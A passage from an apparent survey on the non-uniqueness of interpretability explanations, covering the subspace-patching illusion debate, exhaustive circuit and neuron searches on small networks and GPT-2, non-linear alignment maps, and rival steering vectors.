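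*Position* describes counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for the simplest claims, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with the same random seed and change only h. Claims about concepts are harder to verify, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful". To test this claim, a researcher has to decide which activations carry that recognition and what to hold fixed when changing them, and rival explanations can disagree about both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar distinction. It treats the effect of a fully specified intervention as identifiable, but not the claim that the mechanism is located in the component with the large effect.

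### How much ambiguity a use can tolerate

If two sets of features fit equally well, a user needs to know how much they can differ before the difference affects the task. Joshi and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for three common uses. They describe the ambiguity by how the features a method recovers, h, may relate to a set of true concept values, c = (c₁, c₂, …).

For binary classification they propose affine equivalence, which allows h = Mc + b for any invertible matrix M and any shift b. Each feature can then be a mixture of all the concepts. Suppose c₁ is how French a text is, c₂ is how formal it is, and the method returns h₁ = c₁ + c₂ and h₂ = c₁ − c₂. Neither feature represents French alone, but a classifier can still use them to draw any straight boundary between two classes that it could draw with c₁ and c₂. For example, it can test whether h₁ + h₂ is above 0 instead of whether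 c₁ is, because h₁ + h₂ = 2c₁.

Changing one feature, however, can change several concepts. Raising h₁ by 1 while h₂ stays fixed raises c₁ and c₂ by 0.5 each, so the text becomes more French and more formal. For steering, the proposal is therefore blockwise equivalence, which divides the concepts into groups and allows M to mix them only within a group. If willingness to refuse and an apologetic tone form one group, and French and formality another, a user can increase refusals without changing the language of the answer, but may also get more apologies.

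Knowledge editing means changing one stored fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, without changing the others. The guarantee proposed for this purpose is elementwise equivalence, in which each feature corresponds to a single concept and only the order and scale of the features are left undetermined. A method that meets this guarantee also meets the two weaker ones.

These proposals still need testing. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question which classes are weak enough to achieve but still sufficient for reliable steering or editing. The proposals probably also have exceptions. A user who wants refusals without apologies needs more than blockwise equivalence. A user who wants a single classifier might need less than affine equivalence, because only one direction has to be right. Affine equivalence also guarantees only that a good linear classifier exists, and unrepresentative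 training texts can still lead the user to a different one. Finally, the scheme applies only to features, so it sets no limit on how much two rival circuits may differ.

### A dispute about subspace patching

In one of the field's best-known disputes, two groups largely agreed on the measurements and disagreed on whether they showed an illusion. It concerns subspace patching, which transfers one direction of an activation from another run instead of the whole activation. If a is the activation in the current run, a′ the activation in the other run, and v a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

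a + (v·a′ − v·a)v.

Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to adjust a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. The natural conclusion is that the network stores the relevant information along v.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this conclusion can fail. Its smallest example is a network that takes a number x, computes the hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs y = 2·h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The input reaches the output through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, so h₁ is causally disconnected. The value h₂ is 0 on every input, but changing it would change the output, so h₂ is dormant.

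On x = 1 the network has h = (1, 0, 1), and on x = 5 it has h = (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected value h₁ with the dormant value h₂, adds (2, 2, 0) instead. This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5. Along v, the difference between the runs comes entirely from h₁, which has no effect on the output by itself. The patch moves part of that difference into h₂, which does affect the output, and so opens a pathway that the network never uses on its own.

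Such a patch need not stand out by pushing the activations unusually far. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the edit is never longer than the natural difference between the two runs. Here the edit has a length of about 2.8, and the natural difference, (4, 0, 4), has a length of about 5.7.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Kevin Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use the signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute almost nothing, but DAS found a direction inside it that appeared to carry the signal. The table compares this direction with one that DAS found in the residual stream.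 The first column of numbers shows what share of the model's preference for the right name the patch removes on average. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patched activation | Preference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
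| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the later heads cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and replacing the whole MLP activation has no useful effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues therefore called the MLP direction an interpretability illusion and the residual stream direction a faithful representation. However, *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that the residual stream direction has a larger effect than replacing the entire residual stream at the same place.

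Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test for illusions to h₃, which everyone accepts as the real pathway in the toy network. Removing the part of its direction that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. So h₃ keeps a fifth of its effect and fails the test too.

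That result depends on the length of the vector. The formula for patching assumes a direction of length 1, and stretching (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. But the mixed direction also gives 5 at that length. The toy network has a single output, so the effective part of every direction points the same way, and the test can't distinguish the real pathway from the dormant one. This supports the complaint about the test, at least in the toy network. In GPT-2, the MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so the effective parts of different directions can point different ways.

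The reply's more fundamental point is that whether a pathway counts as dormant depends on the coordinates used to describe the network. The toy network can be described by the sum and difference of h₁ and h₂ instead of by h₁ and h₂ themselves. It then computes x − x + x, with one pathway through h₃ and two others that cancel. Patching along the mixed direction changes only one of the cancelling pathways, which gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In this description no pathway was dormant, and the patch revealed one that was already active. Since the two descriptions are the same network in different coordinates, they predict the same result for every intervention, and no experiment can distinguish them.

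Makelov and colleagues anticipated this. They admit that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, and that it is hard to define the true explanation needed to call another one an illusion. For GPT-2, they think cancelling pathways are the less likely account. Their argument implies that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a direction, and it would be strange if all those MLPs took part. They even found one with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the direction can hardly reflect anything the MLP learned. They also find it improbable that features would be strong individually but cancel almost exactly. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) agrees on that last point, because exact cancellation requires two rows of a weight matrix to be multiples of each other.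 It makes an exception for inputs that vary in only a few directions, which may be relevant when all the test prompts follow a few templates.

Wu and colleagues also doubted that the effect in GPT-2 was large enough to need explaining. In their run, DAS reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, about the same as before, and they interpret 4% as a failure to find any structure. They object to the other measure, the share of the model's preference for the right name that a patch removes, because it can be high even when the model's answer stays the same. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference without changing the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* defends the measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component matters if patching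 it removes half of the preference, even if that alone can't change the answer.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the purpose is stated. If the goal is control, the question is what the model will output after a given patch. Both camps give the same answer, and it doesn't matter whether the pathway was dormant. Makelov and colleagues accept this for fact editing, which is supposed to alter the model. In that case, they think the illusion lies in going on to infer that the fact must have been stored in the edited layer.

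If the goal is to describe how the unmodified model handles the sentence, the question is which components carry the position of the repeated name during a normal run. Here too, the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. One found that replacing the whole MLP activation did not help, and the other concluded that the MLP holds hardly any information about the position. Both accounts contradict the claim that GPT-2 keeps this information in the MLP direction.

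They still disagree about ℰ, the set of descriptions to admit. Makelov and colleagues treat heads and MLPs as meaningful units and consider an explanation that mixes them less principled. Wu and colleagues see no set of coordinates as privileged and would regard well-supported cases of such pathways as interesting latent structure. More patching experiments of the same kind are unlikely to resolve this disagreement.

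A narrower question is whether a patch has used a pathway that is inactive in normal runs, and researchers can build cases where they know the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) gives a real model extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts, then scores methods for detecting interventions that succeed by activating those pathways.

### Choosing a purpose to suit an explanation

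If the verdict on an explanation depends on its purpose, a researcher can look for a purpose that a favourite explanation serves well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that its framework does not prevent this. The paper recommends only that researchers report the task they chose, so that readers can treat the choice as an assumption.

Dropping queries to favour one explanation is easier to notice than some other manipulations. In the two-pathway system, someone who favours the circuit with A alone could drop the queries about interventions, which would lower its risk from 0.2 to 0. But the risk of B alone would also fall to 0, and the circuit with both nodes would still fit. Dropping queries can make a bad explanation fit, but it can't rule out a rival that already fitted exactly. A reader who asks for the rivals' scores will see that the remaining queries don't distinguish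 the three circuits.

Narrowing the class of admissible explanations is more effective. If ℰ contains only the empty circuit and A alone, then A alone is the unique best explanation even on the single query without interventions, but only because ℰ was restricted. This can happen unintentionally. A search that scores only attention heads will never return an MLP, and a paper that uses it may not mention that MLPs were excluded. The choice of error measure can also change the verdict, as the dispute over GPT-2 shows. The same patch looks substantial under one measure (46.7%) and negligible under another (4.2%), and each side had a respectable argument for its choice.

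It helps to decide the purpose before seeing the results, and to let the people who would be harmed by a wrong answer choose the queries. It also helps to vary the task slightly. If an explanation does better than its rivals under one error measure but worse under another that seems equally reasonable, the judgment depends too much on the choice of measure.

It is sometimes reasonable to choose a purpose after finding an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory research from the framework because its aim is to generate hypotheses. For example, a researcher looking for where a model stores a fact may instead find a convenient place to edit it. The researcher should then state the new purpose and test the explanation again on queries that weren't used to find it. Readers who have a different purpose need to do something similar, because evidence that answers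 the researcher's question may not answer theirs.

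## Testing whether an explanation is the only one that fits

To test whether an explanation is unique, a researcher has to look for incompatible explanations that pass the same test. In a network with a handful of neurons, researchers can try every candidate. In a language model, they instead repeat a search with small changes, or penalise it for returning earlier results. Finding one incompatible explanation that passes shows that the original isn't unique, but a search that finds none may have missed some.

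### Why matching inputs and outputs is the weakest test

The simplest test is to check whether an algorithm gives the same outputs as the network. One wrong output is enough to reject an algorithm, but the test doesn't involve the network's internals, so every algorithm with the right outputs passes, and there are usually many. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for XOR that use only AND, OR and NOT and have at most three levels of nesting, treating formulas that differ only in the order of their terms as the same. All 56 have the same truth table, so even testing every possible input cannot distinguish them.

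A search for each formula inside a trained XOR network, using interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), found a perfect alignment for only four of the 56. The other 52 also match the network's outputs, so checking outputs alone would not have ruled them out. That check is enough if the purpose is to predict outputs on inputs like those tested, but it is no evidence for a claim about how the network computes them.

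The test is slightly harder for circuits, because a circuit consists of the network's own weights. If a circuit reproduces the outputs when it runs alone, that part of the network can produce the behaviour. But it may do something else when the rest of the network is running, and the test doesn't show what the circuit computes.

### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and searched it exhaustively from both ends.

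They started with the "where" by running every possible circuit as a network of its own, with all other nodes and edges removed. Of these circuits, 85 made no errors. They interpreted each of the 85 layer by layer. For every neuron, they looked for a threshold that splits its activations into 0s and 1s that match the output of a logic gate applied to the neurons before it. Where several gates fitted, they kept all of them. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

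The "what"-first search tested only two algorithms, but tried every group of neurons as a possible location for each intermediate value. It found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, excluding those contained in another mapping, and each algorithm had some. So neither the algorithm nor its location was unique under either strategy, and this one small network had 45,702 explanations that passed.

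When the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. The true number of circuit interpretations is higher, because the researchers skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

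Fewer explanations might fit a network that learns more tasks. To test this, the researchers trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, but changes beyond four gates were not statistically significant. Language models learn far more tasks than these networks and are also far larger, and the experiments do not show which difference has the stronger effect on the number of explanations.

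Changing the training did not produce a unique explanation either. Training to a very low error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of places where each one fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

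The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in the MNIST dataset. Its hidden layers had 128, 128, 3, 3 and 3 neurons, too many to search, so they searched only the part from the first three-neuron layer onward. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. The whole network must have at least as many, because each of these can be attached to the unchanged earlier layers. Multiple valid circuits therefore still exist with real images and a larger network. However, the circuits counted differ only in the last few neurons, so the count is not evidence about what happens inside wide layers.

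### How much of the count is trivial variation?

The large numbers overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues ignored swaps of the labels 0 and 1, but other duplicates remain.

Some circuits differ from others only by extra edges that have no effect. If a circuit is perfect and ten more edges would not change its output, adding any subset of the ten also gives a perfect circuit, for 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in all. Requiring the smallest circuit excludes these extra edges. But the researchers report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

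Many interpretations describe the same values in different ways. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. In the first four, neuron a in the first hidden layer computes NAND, neuron b next to it computes NOR, and a neuron in the second hidden layer computes either "a OR b" or "a". These two descriptions always give the same value, because a is true whenever b is.

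| Input | a (NAND) | b (NOR) | "a OR b" | "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two names could differ in value only if a were 0 while b was 1, and no input produces that combination. The output neuron also has two names that match on every input, which makes four interpretations. The other twenty fall into groups of four in the same way, so the list contains only six different assignments of 0s and 1s to the neurons.

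Even these six are closely related. Neuron a has a high activation when both inputs are off, a middling one when one input is on, and a low one when both are on. It is NAND if the threshold is below the middle value and NOR if it is above. Describing the neuron as counting inputs would cover both.

Still, a difference between names can matter when somebody intervenes on the network. Suppose we take a's activation from the run on (1, 1), where a is 0, and put it into the run on (0, 0), where b is 1. If the next neuron computes "a OR b", its output should stay at 1, but if it computes "a", its output should change to 0. Swapping activations could therefore distinguish the two interpretations, which the interpretation search could not do because it used only combinations that ordinary inputs produce.

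The mappings contain duplicates too. In the same network, the four formulas that passed have twelve perfect mappings between them. One formula combines OR with NAND and another combines NOR with AND, but they use the same neurons with the labels reversed. The remaining two formulas pair up in the same way, so counting each pair of duplicate mappings once leaves six. These six differ in substance, because OR can be in either of two neurons and the longer formula checks OR twice. The explanation is still not unique, and someone who wants to edit the neuron that holds OR can't tell from these mappings which one it is. But this network has only a handful of serious rival explanations, rather than thousands.

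### What passes when the map can be anything

In these experiments, each variable of the algorithm corresponded to a group of neurons. Researchers who study language models usually match a variable to a direction or subspace instead, as DAS does. This assumes that networks encode information linearly, which the definition of causal abstraction does not require. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and allows any reversible map from a layer's activations to a new set of numbers. The researcher swaps the numbers that represent a variable, then maps the result back to activations.

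They proved that a perfect alignment then exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it, under these conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to compute the algorithm's variables in the right order.

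Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for current networks. They prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely meet the condition about distinct activations, if we ignore rounding.

The theorem's conditions show why an unrestricted map can fit different algorithms. Suppose a layer has different activations for each of the four XOR inputs. The map can then work like a lookup table, taking the activations for (1, 0) and returning whatever intermediate values the chosen algorithm has on that input. After a swap, the variables may have a combination of values that no input produces. The map still has to turn them back into activations, and these can be ones that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The theorem doesn't apply to the two-neuron XOR network from an earlier section because (1, 0) and (0, 1) give that network identical activations.

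With an unrestricted map, activation swaps rule out hardly any algorithm that passes output matching, even though swaps are the strongest test in common use and output matching is the weakest.

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on real networks and measured IIA on examples not used to train the maps. In one task, a small network received four vectors and had to determine whether the answer to "are the first two equal?" was the same as the answer to "are the last two equal?". With linear maps, the IIA of an algorithm that checks both equalities fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the information sits earlier in the network. With a flexible non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the information sits. The same kind of map reached over 80% IIA on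 a network with random weights.

The language-model experiments used indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm had a single intermediate variable for the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in Pythia models with random weights. Because these models cannot do the task at all, the maps must have been doing it. The researchers also followed the 410-million-parameter model through its training. The most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

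The one algorithm that failed copies the first of the four vectors into a variable before computing the answer. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every type of map. The researchers attribute this to a map that was too small, because further experiments suggested that the network does retain the vector. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and finding it or making it work on new inputs may be hard. Even so, false alignments in random networks reached high accuracy on unseen examples.

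The theorem doesn't apply if the map is restricted to linear functions, but that restriction can also hide a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and they know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. Comparing the model with an untrained copy helps a little. The linear map approached a perfect IIA only as the model learned the task, so its success depends on something the model learned, unlike the success of the most flexible map. But more than one linear alignment may pass this comparison.

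### Searching a language model for a different circuit

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can search for one unlike those already found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, mainly with GPT-2 Small, on IOI and eight other common test tasks. Most of their circuits are what they call sheaves, which must perform the task with all other edges set to zero. This is a stricter test than patching, because patched activations outside the circuit still contain useful information.

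Their search gives every edge in the model a number for how likely the circuit is to keep it, and adjusts these numbers by gradient descent. It minimises

L = L_fidelity + λ_s·L_sparsity + λ_c·L_complete + λ_o·L_overlap,

where the λs are weights. The fidelity term rewards good performance and the sparsity term rewards small circuits. The completeness term requires the rest of the model to do badly without the circuit. The last term, which is new, penalises edges that an earlier circuit already contains.

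For IOI, the method found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289, out of roughly 32,500. Both chose the right name over the wrong one on every prompt, and the rest of the model did no better than guessing without either of them. The two circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. On the other tasks, the overlap ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%.

Some of this difference comes from the penalty, since two IOI circuits from runs without it overlapped by 18.5%. Comparing edges also makes the circuits look more different than comparing components does. Of the attention heads and MLPs that appear in either circuit, 64.2% appear in both, though a large overlap is unsurprising because each circuit uses about 70% of the model's heads and MLPs. The circuits differ mostly in how information flows between these components.

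Chen and colleagues also ran the search twenty times per task. The table gives the results for IOI.

| Search | Edges in all 20 circuits | Edges in at least one | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random seeds only | 20 | 6,560 | 99.95% |
| With the overlap penalty | 11 | 7,382 | 99.59% |

They conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core, but the circuits for IOI seem to share a small core, with hundreds of other edges that vary from run to run. A typical circuit contains about 3% of the edges, so if the search picked edges at random, we would not expect any edge to appear in all twenty circuits. Eleven edges did, despite a penalty against reusing them, and those eleven alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time.

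Other search methods were also unstable. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, found different circuits when the researchers changed only the order in which it visited the attention heads within a layer. EAP found different circuits when they changed only the names in the prompts. Edge Pruning's circuits were more alike under a more demanding objective, but they still differed considerably. The least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the method had to favour the right name, and by 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next words.

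High accuracy in these experiments shows that a circuit can choose between two names by itself. Chen and colleagues also claim that the alternative circuits are already active when the model runs normally, unlike backup pathways that take over after damage. Accuracy alone cannot establish this, because a search through so many combinations of edges may assemble a working circuit that the full model does not use when it runs normally. Running the same search on a model with random weights would be a useful control.

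### Three edges that do most of the task

Starting from the eleven common edges, Chen and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that still worked and found one with three edges. These run from the input to the first MLP, from there to an attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. On its own, this circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

The circuit's missing edges are a clue to its algorithm. An attention head's queries and keys determine which words it attends to, and its values determine what information it copies from them. In this circuit, the MLP feeds only the values. The queries and keys receive no input, so the head's attention cannot depend on the content of the words. The head could still succeed by counting, because the wrong name always appears twice in these prompts and the right name once. This is a guess, but it is easy to test with prompts that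 mention both names equally often. If it is correct, the circuit solves the test prompts by a shortcut quite unlike the algorithm in the usual account, which relies on the position of the repeated name.

Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or more, so no single edge is indispensable. Removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%, which is worse than guessing, because the model ranked the wrong name higher on most prompts. As in the two-pathway system, removing one component at a time is misleading.

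The edges are harder to replace as a group. When the researchers prohibited all three, the search could not find a circuit that chose the right name more than 80% of the time. It succeeded when they split the task in two, with one circuit for prompts in which the right name comes first and another for prompts in which it comes second. They take this as evidence that the core is dispensable. But a circuit for only one of these orders has an easier task, since it could always choose the name in the same position. By the definition of incompatible explanations, it does not conflict with a circuit that handles both orders. On the full task, their results support the weaker conclusion that no single edge is indispensable.

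### A counting argument for rival circuits

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's scores for the possible answers, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. There are then far more circuits than noticeably different sums. With 20 edges, for example, there are 184,756 possible circuits of 10 edges each. If we sort them into 1,000 boxes so that circuits in the same box have nearly equal sums, at least one box must contain 185 or more. If a box contains enough circuits, two of them must have few edges in common. If the right answer's score is also far enough above the others, both circuits give the same answers despite the small difference between their sums.

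The argument has gaps. Counting shows that two circuits resemble each other, but not that either resembles the full model. To show that, the theorem has to assume that cutting the model down to a circuit changes its scores by less than half the margin. The assumption that effects are additive is also strong for a network with many non-linear steps.

Each new test prompt multiplies the number of boxes. The proof uses a simplified graph of GPT-2 Small with 156 removable edges, and so at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. If each prompt contributes one score and each score has only two boxes, a test with 156 prompts has 2¹⁵⁶ boxes, so counting no longer guarantees that two circuits share a box. Rival circuits may still exist, since similar prompts tend to produce similar scores, but the evidence for them in real models comes from the experiments.

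### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers can search a language model exhaustively if they first restrict the search to a few components. Ömer Tekin Yavuz did this in the preprint *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*. He started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which the model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. After Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. This shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether removing a different group would have had the same effect.

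Yavuz studied three smaller models, using his own groups of 12 neurons. Each group has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets. He used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the first step gives Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the question about the first step alone. He then measured the margin, which is the model's score for "Scar" minus its score for "Simba", and counted the answer as flipped if the margin became negative.

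| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answer the full group flips | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions whose answer 12 random neurons flip | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest flipping subset | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Of the questions whose answers the full group flips, the last row counts those where two subsets with no neurons in common each flip the answer too. In those cases, neither subset is the only set of neurons that controls the answer.

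Finding disjoint subsets of neurons that each flip the answer doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 and the margin starts at 3.5. Any four neurons then flip the answer, so the group contains three disjoint subsets that do so, even though all the neurons contribute in the same way. The measurements look somewhat like this. Effects accumulated smoothly as more neurons were patched, and the sum of the single-neuron effects, scaled down, fitted them fairly well. Disjoint subsets also existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a starting margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs a new test.

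The search is exhaustive only within the 12 selected neurons. Where every pair of flipping subsets shared a neuron, a disjoint alternative may still exist elsewhere in the model. The preprint also counts disjoint subsets using only the margin, without checking what the model would write. It does generate text for four subsets of four neurons on the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B. All four produce "Simba", but they all contain the same two neurons, so no two are disjoint. These are pilot results, since the preprint tests at most 11 questions per model.

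### A group that passes the usual controls

Yavuz also warns about controls. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. He selected the 12 neurons whose removal most reduced the margin and ran several checks on them.

| Check | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Set the 12 neurons to zero | Margin falls by 27% | The answer depends on their activations |
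| Set 12 random neurons to zero | Almost no change | The effect is not a result of removing just any 12 neurons |
| Set the same 12 neurons to zero on ten new questions | Margin falls by 24% | The effect is not limited to the original questions |
| Replace their activations with those from other capital questions | Almost no change | There is no sign that they carry information about the particular question |

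The last check makes it very doubtful that these neurons retrieve the capital, though a researcher might well report that they do after the first three. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so setting them to zero removed an almost constant signal that the model needs to answer, whatever the country. Good transfer to new questions seems to support the retrieval explanation, but one would also expect it from such a signal.

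A random control tests whether the chosen neurons matter more than others. Testing whether they carry the content in question requires replacing their activations with realistic ones that have different content. The neurons for the two-step questions did better on this check, because activations from a different question disrupted the answer. They also affected other questions much less than their own. But the disruption is evidence against a simple interpretation of the Simba result. Activations from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by a median of 85% to 92% of its starting value, compared with 152% to 189% for activations from the matching first step. A good part of the effect therefore comes from damaging the old answer, and Yavuz does not claim that the neurons encode only the answer to the first step.

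## Steering and editing a model with non-unique explanations

Someone who only wants to change what a model does may not care whether an explanation is unique. If two vectors both make a model more polite, they can use either one. But people test a vector on some prompts and then use it on others, where two vectors that had the same effect in testing can have different effects. Researchers also sometimes treat a successful change as evidence of how or where the model represents something. Other explanations that account for the change equally well undermine that inference, even when the change works perfectly.

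### How to make and use a steering vector

To make a steering vector for formality, a researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ in formality, for example a request for a professional email about the last quarter and a request for a text to a friend about it. The researcher runs the model on each prompt, records the activations h at one layer, and averages the differences within the pairs:

v = average of [h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)],

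where x⁺ is the formal prompt and x⁻ the casual one. To steer the model, the researcher replaces h with h + αv at the same layer while the model writes its answer. A larger α pushes harder, and a negative α pushes towards casual language.

Researchers call this method difference in means. Other methods can start from the same prompts and return different vectors. One takes the direction along which a linear classifier separates formal from casual activations. Another takes the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. A researcher can also pick an SAE feature that seems to represent formality.

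A steering vector's effect depends on the layers after it. Adding a vector v with strength α changes the model's output scores by about α·J(x)v when the change to the activations is small. The Jacobian J(x) is a matrix with a row for each output score and a column for each activation, and each entry is the change in that score per unit change in that activation. The Jacobian depends on the prompt x because the later layers are nonlinear.

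### Three vectors with the same effect

Suppose a layer has three activations and one output score measures formality. On prompt A, the score's response to the activations is (2, 1, 0), so raising the first activation by 1 raises the score by 2, and changing the third has no effect. On prompt B, the response is (2, 0, 1). To find how much the score shifts when we add a vector to the activations, we multiply the vector by the response entry by entry and add up the results.

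| Vector | Shift on prompt A | Shift on prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 5) | 2 | 7 |

If the three vectors have the same effects on every test prompt as on prompt A, testing can't distinguish them, and the choice among them doesn't matter for prompts of that kind. But on prompt B, the second vector has no effect, and the third has more than three times the effect of the first.

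The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) differ by (0, 0, 5), which has no effect on prompt A. For a given prompt, the directions that have no effect on any output make up the null space of the Jacobian. Adding one of them to a steering vector changes nothing on that prompt, but it may on another, as (0, 0, 5) does on prompt B. A difference has no effect on either prompt only if it lies in both null spaces, which here contain only the multiples of (1, −2, −2) in common. The vector (2, −2, −2) therefore has the same effect as (1, 0, 0) on A and B. A third prompt with the response (0, 1, 0) would distinguish these two vectors, since their shifts would be −2 and 0, and no nonzero direction would then lack an effect on all three prompts.

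Rival vectors can also differ in their side effects on a single prompt. Suppose the model has a second score on prompt A, for bringing up legal matters, with response (0, 0, 1), so adding a vector changes the score by the vector's third coordinate. The vector (1, 0, 5) raises this score by 5 and the other two don't change it, but a user who measures only formality won't notice the difference. A researcher could easily end up with such a vector by taking all the formal prompts from contracts. *Position* proposes blockwise and elementwise guarantees for steering and editing to limit this kind of mixing.

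The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) are orthogonal (at right angles), but both have a component along (2, 1, 0), the only direction that matters on prompt A. Real models have room for many more such vectors. In Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with 2,048 activations per position, a 2024 search found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors, most of which made the model answer in code. The search started from one code-producing vector of length 7 at layer 8 and used gradient descent to find others that had the same effect on layer 16 for a single prompt.

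The new vectors were much longer, around 20 in length, and those shrunk to length 7 stopped working. Perhaps they all work through a small component along one common direction. If 800 orthogonal vectors of length 20 have equal components along one direction, each component can be at most 20/√800, or about 0.7, so nearly all of each vector would be irrelevant to producing code. Averages of several vectors also produced code once scaled back up, which fits this explanation. Even if the explanation is wrong, finding 800 vectors that produce code doesn't show that the model represents code in 800 ways.

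### Evidence that steering vectors are not unique

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that steering vectors are never identifiable from a model's behaviour without further assumptions. Their proof notes that if v₀ is in the null space, meaning it has no effect on the outputs, then v + βv₀ has the same effect as v for any number β, at least while the linear approximation holds. Infinitely many vectors therefore steer the model in the same way.

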